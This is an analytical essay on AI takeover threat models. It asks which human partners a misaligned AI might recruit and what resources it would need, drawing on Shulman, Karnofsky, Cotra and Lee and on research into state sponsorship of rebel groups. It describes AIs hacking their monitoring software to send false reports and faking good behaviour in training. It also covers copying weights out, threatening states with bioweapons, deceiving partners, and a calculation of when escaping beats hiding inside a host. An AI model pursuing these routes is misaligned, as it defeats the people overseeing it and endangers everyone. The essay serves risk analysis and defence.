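# Which human partners a misaligned AI would seek, and why

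## Threat models in which an AI takes human partners

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. The literature on it mostly concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such goals need not be hostile to anyone. The usual argument, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, is that power and resources help with almost any final goal, so a capable system has a reason to gather them whatever its goal is. People would try to disable or correct a system they caught doing this, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats that prospect as an incentive for the system to disempower them first.

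An AI takeover has never happened, but AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can already do complex tasks that would take a person hours, days or even weeks, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). They can also try to manipulate people. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a British government test in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

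Threat models for AI takeover describe the steps by which it might happen. They differ in how much the AI does by itself, and in some it relies on human partners. A partner is any human group that gives a misaligned AI resources, protection or labour, whether or not the group knows whom it is helping. The term covers both a ministry that signs an agreement with the AI and a warehouse crew that doesn't know who rents the building.

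Political scientists who study governments that fight through others use two more terms. A patron supplies money, arms, technology or shelter in return for service. A proxy acts on the patron's behalf but keeps aims of its own. A government that arms a rebel movement across the border is a patron, and it soon faces the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when their aims differ from yours and you cannot see everything they do. The rebels may sell the rifles or save them for another war. Between an AI and a group of people, either side can be the patron. An AI is the patron if it gives people weapon designs in return for service, and a government is the patron if it shelters an AI's servers on the same terms. The government's principal-agent problem is unusually bad because the AI may be smarter than the people inspecting it.

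### The AI that acts alone

The best-known model of a takeover by a single AI comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the sixth chapter, describes it in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main driver of its own improvement, and its abilities increase steeply. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

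This scenario depends on the level of ability it assumes. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including hacking, strategy, technology research and social manipulation, and he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. Human help has a place in the scenario, since "getting support" is one use of social manipulation, but an AI with abilities this far beyond everyone else's has little need of human partners.

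The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse; Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's. If Davis is right, even a very intelligent AI would lack things it couldn't quickly get through intelligence alone, such as land, factories and soldiers, and would have to get them from people who already have them. That possibility is the main reason to study which partners an AI would seek.

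### Human allies in the literature, 2022–2023

The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, drops the assumption that the AI would be vastly superior to humans. It instead supposes a very large number of AIs with roughly human skills. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal in number to something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The essay paraphrases Bostrom as saying that an AI could generate wealth for itself or "any human allies", and then gives such allies a role in its own scenario.

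Most of this population's servers sit in a few places, so people who realised what was going on could attack them or switch them off. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies can provide one. The AIs might win them over by manipulation, deception or threats, or by a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies buy the land and rent the machines in their own names. Alternatively, the AIs make a deal with a government to help defend some territory. Karnofsky expects such a site to grow until people hesitate to attack it, much as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

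Critics found this too abstract. *Trajectories to 2036* objects that the essay implicitly sets all human-level AIs against all humans, and *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that it leaves out the likely geopolitical context. The criticism is strong because Karnofsky's own scenario has people on both sides. Once some humans help the AIs, how humans are divided matters more than how many there are, and the essay says little about which of them would help or what rivalries would motivate them.

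*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how "rogue AIs", systems that pursue goals against our interests, could ally with factions, organisations or states and play them off against one another. An AI would strengthen its allies in return for protection and resources. For instance, it might offer advanced weapons to lagging countries that could not otherwise get them. It could also hire people as labourers and as armed guards for its hardware.

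Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the AI could build hidden access into any technology it develops for an ally, as the programmer Ken Thompson once gave himself a secret way into computers that ran Unix. The technology would strengthen the ally against its human rivals but leave it more vulnerable to the AI. All this takes up only a few sentences of a long survey, and they give no argument that a state would accept the AI's help. They also point out that an AI may not need to struggle for power at all if people gradually hand over control and discover the problem years later.

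### Shulman's bargain

The same year, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman gave the fullest account of an AI that bargains with states, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman starts from what we know about hacking, weapons and power politics, assumes that the AI handles people at least as well as effective human politicians do, and asks how much leverage it would have. He doesn't claim to predict the details.

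He assumes a world with many AI systems, all of which would take over if they could, and which can coordinate well enough to act at the same time. This strong assumption rules out having AIs police other AIs, a safeguard that several safety plans rely on.

The AIs first hack the computers they run on. All the tools people use to train, monitor and correct them are software on those machines, so a successful intrusion disables these controls while human staff keep receiving reports that nothing is wrong. Shulman thinks people may lose to the AIs at this point, long before any soldiers or robots are involved.

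From here the AIs could stay on the computers of the organisation hosting them and wait while people build them more chips and robots. In a different scenario, they act early and bargain with outsiders. They might act early because waiting risks discovery, or because a newer generation of AI could replace them. Anyone who expects misaligned AIs to be patient should therefore consider such bargaining less likely.

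An AI that has to act quickly has enormous mental resources but almost no physical ones, and its opponents can still destroy its servers. Shulman therefore expects it to favour moves that depend more on knowledge than on equipment, and his first example is stealing money to hire people. Patel was sceptical because opening a bank account takes a physical person and the financial system is full of delays and rules. Shulman partly agreed. He said tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build "a nation-scale military", but would allow a range of quiet, illicit actions. For anything larger, the AI has to make a deal with someone who already has territory and industry.

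The AI brings a threat and an offer. The threat is a biological weapon that could kill most people. An AI with such a weapon would have the bargaining power of a superpower, and leaders who might otherwise bomb the server farms would first have to consider the danger to their own populations. Shulman thought the threat would deter many countermeasures but could not deliver a takeover by itself.

In Shulman's scenario, an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and offers a deal to the leaders of states that have large resources but lag behind in AI, and of governments on bad terms with much of the world. The state provides physical infrastructure, and workers to build robots or server farms that the AI will control. In return, it gets technology and a chance to catch up with its rivals. Shulman admitted that there would "obviously" be trust issues, but suggested that the AI could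 partly address them by handing over some things whose benefits the state can verify at once. The AI can also argue that refusing won't make the problem go away, since the leading powers will press on and some other government or organisation may take the deal.

The AI also wouldn't need many allies, because it could make each one more powerful by improving its targeting, sensors and planning. Shulman compared this to the Iraq wars, where he put the ratio of losses in the initial invasions at about 100 to 1, largely because one side's weapons were accurate. Allies with such an advantage could soon become too dangerous to attack, which would protect the new factories on their soil. He also cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where local allies did most of the fighting and later lost their own independence.

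Patel objected, asking what government would be "stupid enough" to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a sound strategy. He could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that needed a server farm, but he hoped no state would knowingly make such a Faustian bargain.

Shulman answered, "One might hope that," then listed what the AI could say and do. It could argue that it never agreed to be governed by the officials in charge and has no inherent wish to harm humanity. It could promise its helpers a better deal afterwards, which would be somewhat believable because the AI would give up little by keeping its word. It could threaten a leader's life as well as the nation's survival. And it would negotiate better than the best human politicians, using stolen information about the person it was dealing with. Patel then gave an example that went against his own objection. Lyndon Johnson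 persuaded shrewd southern conservatives for decades that he was on their side, and as president did the opposite of what they had backed him to do.

The stronger point in Shulman's reply is that an AI could approach many possible partners, though the reply doesn't establish that any particular government would agree. If an AI approached ten, each with a 90% chance of refusing, and each decided independently, the chance that all ten would refuse would be only about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). Real decisions would not be independent, though. A government that refused could warn the others, and a public warning might leave the AI with effectively one chance instead of ten. When Patel brought up superhuman propaganda, Shulman said that none of these tools was "a magic weapon" and that people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion. In his account, the AI's strength comes from combining the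 tools.

### Hired hands, unwitting partners and knowing allies

These accounts use words like "ally" and "recruit" for quite different relationships. It helps to sort these relationships by what the people know and why they cooperate.

| Relation | What the people know | Why they go along | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired hands | That somebody will pay for a job | Money, one task at a time | Missed payments, or a job that looks too risky |
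| Unwitting partners | Not that they work for an AI, or not what the AI is after | Their ordinary interests, which the work seems to serve | Discovering the truth |
| Knowing allies | That they are dealing with an AI that has aims of its own | Expected gain, or fear | A better alternative, or the belief that the AI will betray them |

The guards and labourers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* are hired. Shulman's AI also pays people, some of them criminals, to act "under false appearances", so they are both hired and unwitting. Hiring is also the form of recruitment closest to what people monitor AI systems for today. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators that people are losing control of an AI. They place "recruiting human assistance" under the unauthorised acquisition of resources, along with obtaining permissions the system should not have.

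Unwitting partners can hold far more power than hired ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a scenario in which AI personal assistants feed their users biased information, manipulate them emotionally and take over more and more of their decisions, until the AIs in effect run large corporations while the executives still sign everything. An AI's own developer may also be an unwitting partner. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published threat models, describes the argument that a model could fake good behaviour in training to win trust and deployment, and seize power only later.

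A state can also be an unwitting partner. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario from early 2026 made with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a misaligned AI called Agent-4 that expects its developer to shut it down. Agent-4 keeps a solo escape as a last resort, because on its own it would have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets a rival state's hackers steal a copy of it. The humans on the rival's side don't know that Agent-4 allowed the theft. Its ally there is a second AI, which already runs most of the rival's leading laboratory. Unlike the AI in Shulman's story, Agent-4 gets a state's resources without having to persuade any leader to make a bargain, so Patel's question about foolish governments doesn't arise. Agent-4 does later consider an open deal with humans as an alternative to disempowering them.

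Knowing allies are the hardest to explain because they have to accept a risk that the other two groups don't see. The clearest examples are the lagging power in Shulman's scenario and anyone who accepts the promise of better treatment in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay. Authors disagree about when human help would matter most. In Shulman's scenario, the AI seeks help early because it lacks factories. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), recruited collaborators help the AI late, when it is outpacing what remains of human governments.

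### The difference from a coup with obedient AI

People might also use AI to seize power for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could do this, and describes three sources of danger: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. In these scenarios, the AI does what the people it serves want. A misaligned AI that works with hired hands, unwitting partners or knowing allies instead pursues goals that nobody meant to give it, and those people serve its goals whatever they believe they are doing.

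The two dangers also differ in how much they depend on people. Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Forethought worries that AI would let a leader do without them. A misaligned AI in search of partners has plenty of intellectual labor but too little physical labor, so it needs people. As long as that lasts, people can still hinder it by refusing to help.

Remedies for human power grabs and for misaligned AI overlap only in part. An audit that looks for secret loyalty to a chief executive might also find goals that nobody deliberately gave the AI. Forethought recommends sharing powerful systems among several independent groups so that no small group has sole access. This would be much less useful if all the groups ran the same misaligned AI and could not control it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, accordingly lists misaligned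 AI agents as threat actors separately from human ones such as terrorist organisations.

A borderline case is a coup staged with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to the plotters. Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. The plotters would be the systems' partners without knowing it, because they would believe the systems worked for them. This case differs from an ordinary AI-enabled coup in who could call the operation off, but the plotters might learn that only when they tried to stop it.

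## What an AI would need from partners

A misaligned AI needs people for as long as people control the hardware it runs on and the equipment it would use to act. It needs computers, electricity, new chips and repairs, as well as factories and robots if it is to grow. It also needs legal standing, because an AI can't sign a lease or own land in its own name, and it needs territory and armed protection if anyone is likely to try to switch it off. It might be able to buy some of these things and steal others without a willing partner.

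| Need | How far money goes | How far hacking goes |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Rents them, if some person or firm acts as the customer | Takes over machines already running, until the owner notices |
| Electricity | Buys it, up to what the local grid can spare | Hardly anywhere, since an intruder can't generate power |
| New chips | Buys a place in the queue | Steals designs, but not the plants that make the chips |
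| Repair | Hires technicians | Hardly anywhere |
| Factories | Builds them, over a year or more | Halts or misdirects production, but can't replace the workers |
| Robots | Buys them | Seizes many at once, probably for a short time |
| Legal standing | Pays people to sign and own things | Alters records, until somebody checks them |
| Territory and armed protection | Hires guards, who can't hold off an army | Disables some of an attacker's systems for a while |

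Money would be more useful to an AI than hacking because most of what it lacks is work that somebody has to keep doing. Even if it seized a server by hacking, someone would still have to maintain the cooling system. Money helps least with protection, the last row of the table. A firm with a valid contract can call the police, but neither will help if the government that controls the police wants the site closed. Protection against a state has to come from another state, or from a group strong enough to fight one.

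An escaped AI may need more computing hardware than people expect. In the interview with Patel, Shulman pointed out that hard disks are cheap, so storing the model is easy. Running it takes fast memory, and the leading AI chips of 2023 had only 80 or 160 gigabytes each. He gave the example of a model whose weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, fill 80 terabytes. Running a single copy would take 500 to 1,000 of those chips, although that copy could work on many tasks at once. Shulman expected AIs to fit many of their skills into smaller models, which would need fewer chips. He still thought an AI would be most vulnerable in the earliest phase, when it depends on chips that people can identify.

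Robots look like the most promising targets for hacking. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They count driverless cars, drones and household machines as well as humanoids. Their worst cases are coordinated attacks on infrastructure, which might take hours. Hijacked robots would be less useful for building a power station, which takes years, because their owners would not keep charging and repairing them for that long. Many robots can also do only one job, and Vermeer and colleagues recommend that designers keep it that way. They also warn that if robots had taken over infrastructure repair, there might be too few people trained to do it after a large attack. That shortage would also be a problem for an AI that still ran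 on the damaged grid.

### Electricity

An AI's electricity needs are fairly easy to estimate. If a site has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and each draws about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws 150 megawatts, or about 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Based on Shulman's figures for memory, such a site could hold 100 to 200 copies of the 80-terabyte model.

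The table compares this with three national grids, using round numbers for their output.

| National grid | Yearly output | Share used by 100,000 accelerators | Share used by 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 TWh | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Middling | 300 TWh | 0.4% | 4% |
| Small | 10 TWh | 13% | More than the whole output |

Electricity therefore rules out few states as hosts for a first site. The load would be a tiny share of a middling grid's output, and even a small country could supply it by giving up some other industry. But if the site doubled its consumption every year, after three years it would use as much as the small grid produces, after eight as much as the middling grid, and after twelve as much as the large one. Long before then, the partner would have to build power stations, and the turbines, transformers and cables that go with them, faster than any country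 normally does, and its present output is a poor guide to whether it could.

### Machines that make machines

Manufacturing output is the value of what a country's factories produce. Manufacturing depth is the ability to make the machines that make machines, such as machine tools, motors, turbines and the equipment inside chip plants. A country that assembles phones from foreign parts on foreign machines can have high output but hardly any depth.

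Trade normally makes up for this, because a country can import whatever it can't make. A state that sheltered a misaligned AI might lose its imports as soon as others found out. Suppose it has 1,000 machines, and each year a tenth of those remaining wear out. If it can't replace them, it will have about 350 left after ten years, however much they produced. If the machines can make enough new machines to double the stock every year, it will have about a million after ten years.

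Some researchers think a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers this from standard data on US industry. *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for robot factories that use current physical technology, assuming AI does all the thinking. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* allows a few months for feedback loops in software to have their effect and five to 20 years for those outside it. These estimates are for economies that can make everything they need. If an essential part comes only from abroad, growth stops when the stock runs out.

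China accounts for between a quarter and a third of world manufacturing by value added, and the United States for about a sixth. Industrial robots are more concentrated. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million. China installed 354,000 of them (59%), the United States almost 38,500, and Japan about 36,200. The federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

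Who makes the robots matters more for depth than who uses them. China installs more robots than any other country but still relies on foreign suppliers for many of them. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots it installed, or 55%.

Chip fabrication is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC earned roughly 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and it buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from a single Dutch firm, ASML. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that Google designs its own AI chips but depends on TSMC to make them, and that TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. No single country has the whole supply chain, so a partner cut off from trade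 could run the chips it already had, and perhaps make worse ones, but would need years to make the best.

Humanoid robots could in principle replace human workers in plants designed for people. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, and that Barclays estimated around 85% were Chinese. Shipments have grown very fast since then, although nobody knows the exact numbers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gave a rival count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone had shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

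Few humanoid robots do factory work. In Counterpoint Research's figures for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, while 13%, or about 2,900 robots worldwide, went to manufacturing. An AI that hoped to replace a partner's workforce with humanoids would find very few doing the relevant jobs.

Production could speed up in an emergency. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, the research group Epoch AI found that wartime mobilisation and similar shocks raised the growth rate of production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. A partner that can build quickly is worth more to an AI that is short of time, even if another partner makes more goods today.

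Depth also helps explain why an AI might approach a lagging power, as in Shulman's scenario. Such a state may have the industry the AI lacks. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance. If they could, a state's place in the AI race would be a poor guide to its value as a partner.

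### When AI no longer needs human labour

An AI would need human labour until AI systems became self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand their own hardware without it. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed testing for self-sufficiency by asking whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To pass, they would have to repair and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips that keep them running. To grow, they would also need things such as mines for very pure quartz, plants to turn it into silicon wafers, lithography machines and new sources of power. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

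Cotra thinks AI might get there within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoids aren't very useful yet because their AI is poor, in which case better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can heal, while a robot may have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he wrote about them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Once a good humanoid prototype exists, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable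 machines.

That last estimate roughly matches an extrapolation of present growth. Counterpoint Research projects more than 50,000 shipments for 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, they would pass 100 million a year in 2037. But Lee counts from the prototype, and he does not accept today's humanoids as that prototype. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. Lee said that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but that nobody can predict when a machine will become reliable, and he cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a warning.

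They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have and textbooks leave out. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that much more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. These replies are strongest for chip plants, where there is a lot of money to be made. They are weaker for obscure suppliers further up the supply chain, where Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that could learn almost any job.

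For the question of partners, when an AI becomes fully self-sufficient matters less than how many people it needs until then. *The Industrial Explosion* expects a stage in which AI directs human workers, and argues that this alone could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Cotra suggested an extreme version to Lee, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions, while robots do most of the physical work. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but thought it would take far more people, probably tens of millions. Many of the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile.

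If Cotra is right, a company or a large sect might supply all the labour an AI needs, but if Lee is right, the AI needs whole countries, or trade with them. They don't settle the matter, but Lee's point about geography is hard to answer with better AI alone. Cotra's best answer may be that AI could skip conventional robots and design small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. She thinks it is hard to put a very low probability on that, while Lee suspects it would take decades.

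An AI's need for people would fall gradually. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any sector of the economy. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep producing without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow production more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed production up. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and expects AI production, which covers chips, power plants and everything else AI depends on, to reach it later. An AI at adequacy in production could survive without partners, but production would be far slower, so it would still have a reason to keep them until it reached supremacy.

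People have some influence over how quickly this happens, because Cotra's test depends on what machines they have built and connected as well as on what AI can do. If humans still run the power plants, AI systems that could have run them may not manage to build enough robots in time. But Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

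Cotra also warns that AIs could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would not survive either, but they could rule people much earlier. Their need for human labour therefore gives people only limited protection, because people can work under threat or without knowing whom they work for.

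### Why an AI might stay where it is

All of this assumes that the AI looks for partners, which it may not need to do. It already has a host, the organisation that owns and runs its computers, and the host supplies nearly everything in the first table. The host signs the leases, pays for the electricity, orders the chips and employs the technicians, and its country's police and army protect the site from attack. If the AI has quietly taken over the software that monitors it, as in Shulman's scenario, it can leave all this in place and rely on the host as an unwitting partner, without needing a new one.

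Shulman treats this as the central case because there are only so many giant server farms and people know where they are. An AI that depends on them does better to remain unobtrusive while the world's industry builds what it needs. Governments may approve large robot industries, and then robot armies, because they fear that a rival will do so first. The takeover could then consist of a largely automated military disobeying an order.

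People may give the AI the access it needs, so it may not have to steal it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI in more critical places and give it more resources and permissions. It predicts that unless people manage this carefully, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, or could get enough, to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. It recommends giving each system only the permissions its task requires. If misaligned AIs tend to stay with their hosts, that advice matters more than anything governments do about suspicious offers from outside.

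Staying has large advantages for an AI over a bargain with an outside state like the one Shulman imagines. The AI doesn't have to persuade anyone, reveal that it is misaligned or trust a government that might hand it over. The hypothesis also fits the Agent-4 scenario, where a solo escape is the last resort.

Staying is hard, though. Until the AI controls its own servers, it has to deliver whatever its developers reward, including work against its own interests. Shulman's example is an AI that must please its readers with plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. Developers can also test the AI with fake opportunities to misbehave. No human conspiracy has had to work under such conditions, and Shulman calls the AI's situation "astonishingly difficult". An AI that can't break the controls on it may never reach the comfortable position the hypothesis describes.

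Time is the other difficulty. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success if it leaves now and seeks partners. If it stays, it succeeds as long as nobody discovers or replaces it before it is self-sufficient. Let *p* be the yearly chance of discovery or replacement, and *T* the number of years it has to wait. Its chance of lasting that long is (1 − *p*)^*T*, so leaving is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)^*T* < 0.2.

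With a five-year wait, leaving is better only if the yearly risk is above about 28%. The threshold falls to 15% with a ten-year wait, which is roughly Cotra's estimate, and to 3% with Lee's 50 years. The 20% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that both routes are worth the same to the AI and that the risk stays constant. An AI that controlled an automated army might also be able to act before it was self-sufficient. Even so, the longer AI needs human labour, the less attractive waiting should be to a misaligned AI. Someone who shares Lee's doubts about robots should expect a takeover to be harder, but should also take the search for outside partners more seriously.

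Imminent replacement is probably the strongest of the reasons Shulman gives for acting early. If the host is about to switch to a newer model with different goals, *p* is close to 1 and waiting is worth almost nothing. This would not apply if the AI had helped design its successor and passed on its own goals. The AI would have much the same reason to act early if it expected to fail an upcoming inspection, or if the host decided to shut down the project or delete the model. An AI might also leave because its host has plenty of computers but no access to factories or robots, although it could often wait for the host to buy them.

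An AI could both leave and stay by copying itself, with one copy escaping while the original kept working for the host. But if anyone found the escaped copy, the host would have good reason to inspect the original, so the attempt would put the original's safer position at risk.

People who want to prevent a takeover face a trade-off, because better inspections make it harder for a misaligned AI to stay hidden and so give it more reason to leave. Inspections are still worth having, since an undisturbed AI inside its host may be more dangerous than one that has escaped, but they work best when the host has also made it hard to copy the model out. The host should be especially careful just before it replaces or inspects a model. An AI that escaped then would lose its computers, electricity and legal cover all at once, and would have to look for partners in a hurry.

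## How sponsors choose proxies and keep them in line

No AI has yet had to look for partners like this, but governments have long recruited rebels and militias to fight for them. Political scientists have studied whom these governments choose, how they try to keep control and how they lose it. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) starts with a government in a dispute with another. It can do nothing, attack with its own army, support rebels inside the other country, or send troops to fight alongside them. Using rebels spares the government casualties and the unrest they cause at home. Rebels also know the terrain and the people, and they can govern captured land without looking like an occupying army. They give their sponsor some deniability too. When Colombian forces raided a rebel base in Ecuador in 2008, governments in the region quickly condemned the raid but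 ignored the evidence that Venezuela and Ecuador had supported the rebels.

In return for these advantages, the government gives up some control. It can't be sure beforehand how competent or loyal a group is, which economists call the problem of adverse selection. Once the group has the weapons, it may fight half-heartedly, pocket the money or pursue aims its sponsor never approved, which Salehyan calls agency slack. He therefore expects states to use their own forces when their aims are urgent and vital. He also expects weak states to gain less from proxies than strong ones, because weak states find it harder to punish disobedience and withstand retaliation.

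A misaligned AI would share some of a state's reasons for letting others act for it. Deniability would matter even more to an AI that people would shut down if they found it, and local people have contacts and standing that it lacks. But it would have no army to fall back on, so at first it would have to rely on others even for its most important tasks, such as guarding its servers. Salehyan expects a state to keep such important tasks for itself. The AI would also be less able than any state to punish a partner or survive an attack.

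### How many armed groups find a sponsor

Rebel groups often have outside support. *The Political Power of Proxies* (Moghadam and Wyss, 2020) cites a database in which 48% of 443 rebel groups active between 1945 and 2011 had outside support, including alleged support. Using an earlier version of the database and only the first period of each conflict, Salehyan found that 134 of 285 groups (47%) had an explicit or widely accepted foreign patron. Including another 30 groups with an alleged patron would raise the share substantially, to 58%.

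These counts leave out groups too small to have fought a recognised civil war. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, included them and found that 25.7% of armed groups active between 1970 and 2012 had a state sponsor. About 65% of the groups whose conflicts reached 25 battle deaths in a year had a sponsor at some point, compared with about 16% of the rest. The 48% figure therefore overstates the chance that an armed group finds a sponsor, because it covers only groups that had already become fairly dangerous.

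Grauer and Tierney (2018), in *The Arsenal of Insurrection*, found that a rebel group's chance of receiving foreign aid rose from about one in five to about four in five over the last two centuries. The typical patron also changed, from great powers to lesser states and then to non-state actors. They attribute these changes to great-power competition, the spread of the idea that nations should govern themselves, and globalisation. Armed groups today are therefore more used to non-state patrons than those of the nineteenth century were, which might make an anonymous offer from an AI seem less strange.

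These figures don't measure how likely a group would be to accept such an offer. They count groups that received support, so they don't distinguish groups that turned sponsors down from groups that nobody approached.

### Which groups get support

*Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, a 2011 statistical study of rebel groups by Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham, treats sponsorship as a deal that a government has to offer and a group has to accept. It found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive support. Weak groups are of little use to a sponsor, and strong groups have less reason to accept a sponsor's conditions because they can manage without help.

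Hypothetically, suppose sponsors make offers to 10% of weak groups, 50% of middling ones and 90% of strong ones, and that 90%, 50% and 10% of those groups accept, respectively. Then 9% of weak groups, 25% of middling ones and 9% of strong ones get a sponsor.

An AI would probably face the same two limits, but how strong a partner needed to be would depend on the job. A small firm could rent a building for it, but only a state, or something close to one, could protect that building from a major power. A state that leads in AI may be too strong, because it already has powerful systems of its own and could refuse the AI's conditions or seize its servers. That leaves states in the middle, which is another reason to expect an AI to approach a lagging power.

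The 2011 study also found more support for rebels who had a constituency abroad, such as members of the same ethnic group, and for those whose government had an international rival. If a government saw an escaped AI as a weapon against its rival, the AI would be in the rebels' position, and governments with active disputes would be the most tempted to shelter it. Better relations between rivals might then reduce the risk, even if that was not their purpose.

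In Rubin and Malone's data, groups were more likely to have a sponsor if they had a political wing, experienced fighters, or ethnic kin in a neighbouring state or major power, or if they had formed among refugees. Of these and other factors, the best predictors of sponsorship were how poor the neighbourhood was and whether the target state was in a military dispute with another state. A political wing, a shared religion and combat experience came next. A political wing is a sign to a sponsor that the leaders can organise people and control their fighters.

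Sponsors sometimes support a group before it has proved itself in battle. Rubin and Malone cite another dataset in which 81 of 126 foreign-backed groups that fought civil wars first received support before their conflict reached 25 deaths in a year. Governments have occasionally created groups themselves, as when Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa helped form the Renamo rebels in Mozambique.

Rubin and Malone mainly asked whether sponsorship turns small groups into serious ones. They compared a model that predicted civil war from a group's other characteristics with one that also included sponsorship, and concluded that sponsorship added little to the predictions. The Abu Nidal Organization had substantial help from Egypt, Iraq and Libya but never fought a civil war, while Peru's Sendero Luminoso fought one without foreign support. On this evidence, sponsors tend to back groups that are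 already capable.

This counts somewhat against Shulman's claim that an AI would need few allies because it could make each one much more powerful. Past sponsors also found that their help provoked others to help the opposing side. American and South African support for the UNITA rebels in Angola brought in Soviet and Cuban support for the government, which left the balance between the two sides roughly unchanged. An AI that armed one state could expect that state's rivals to respond, perhaps with AI systems of their own.

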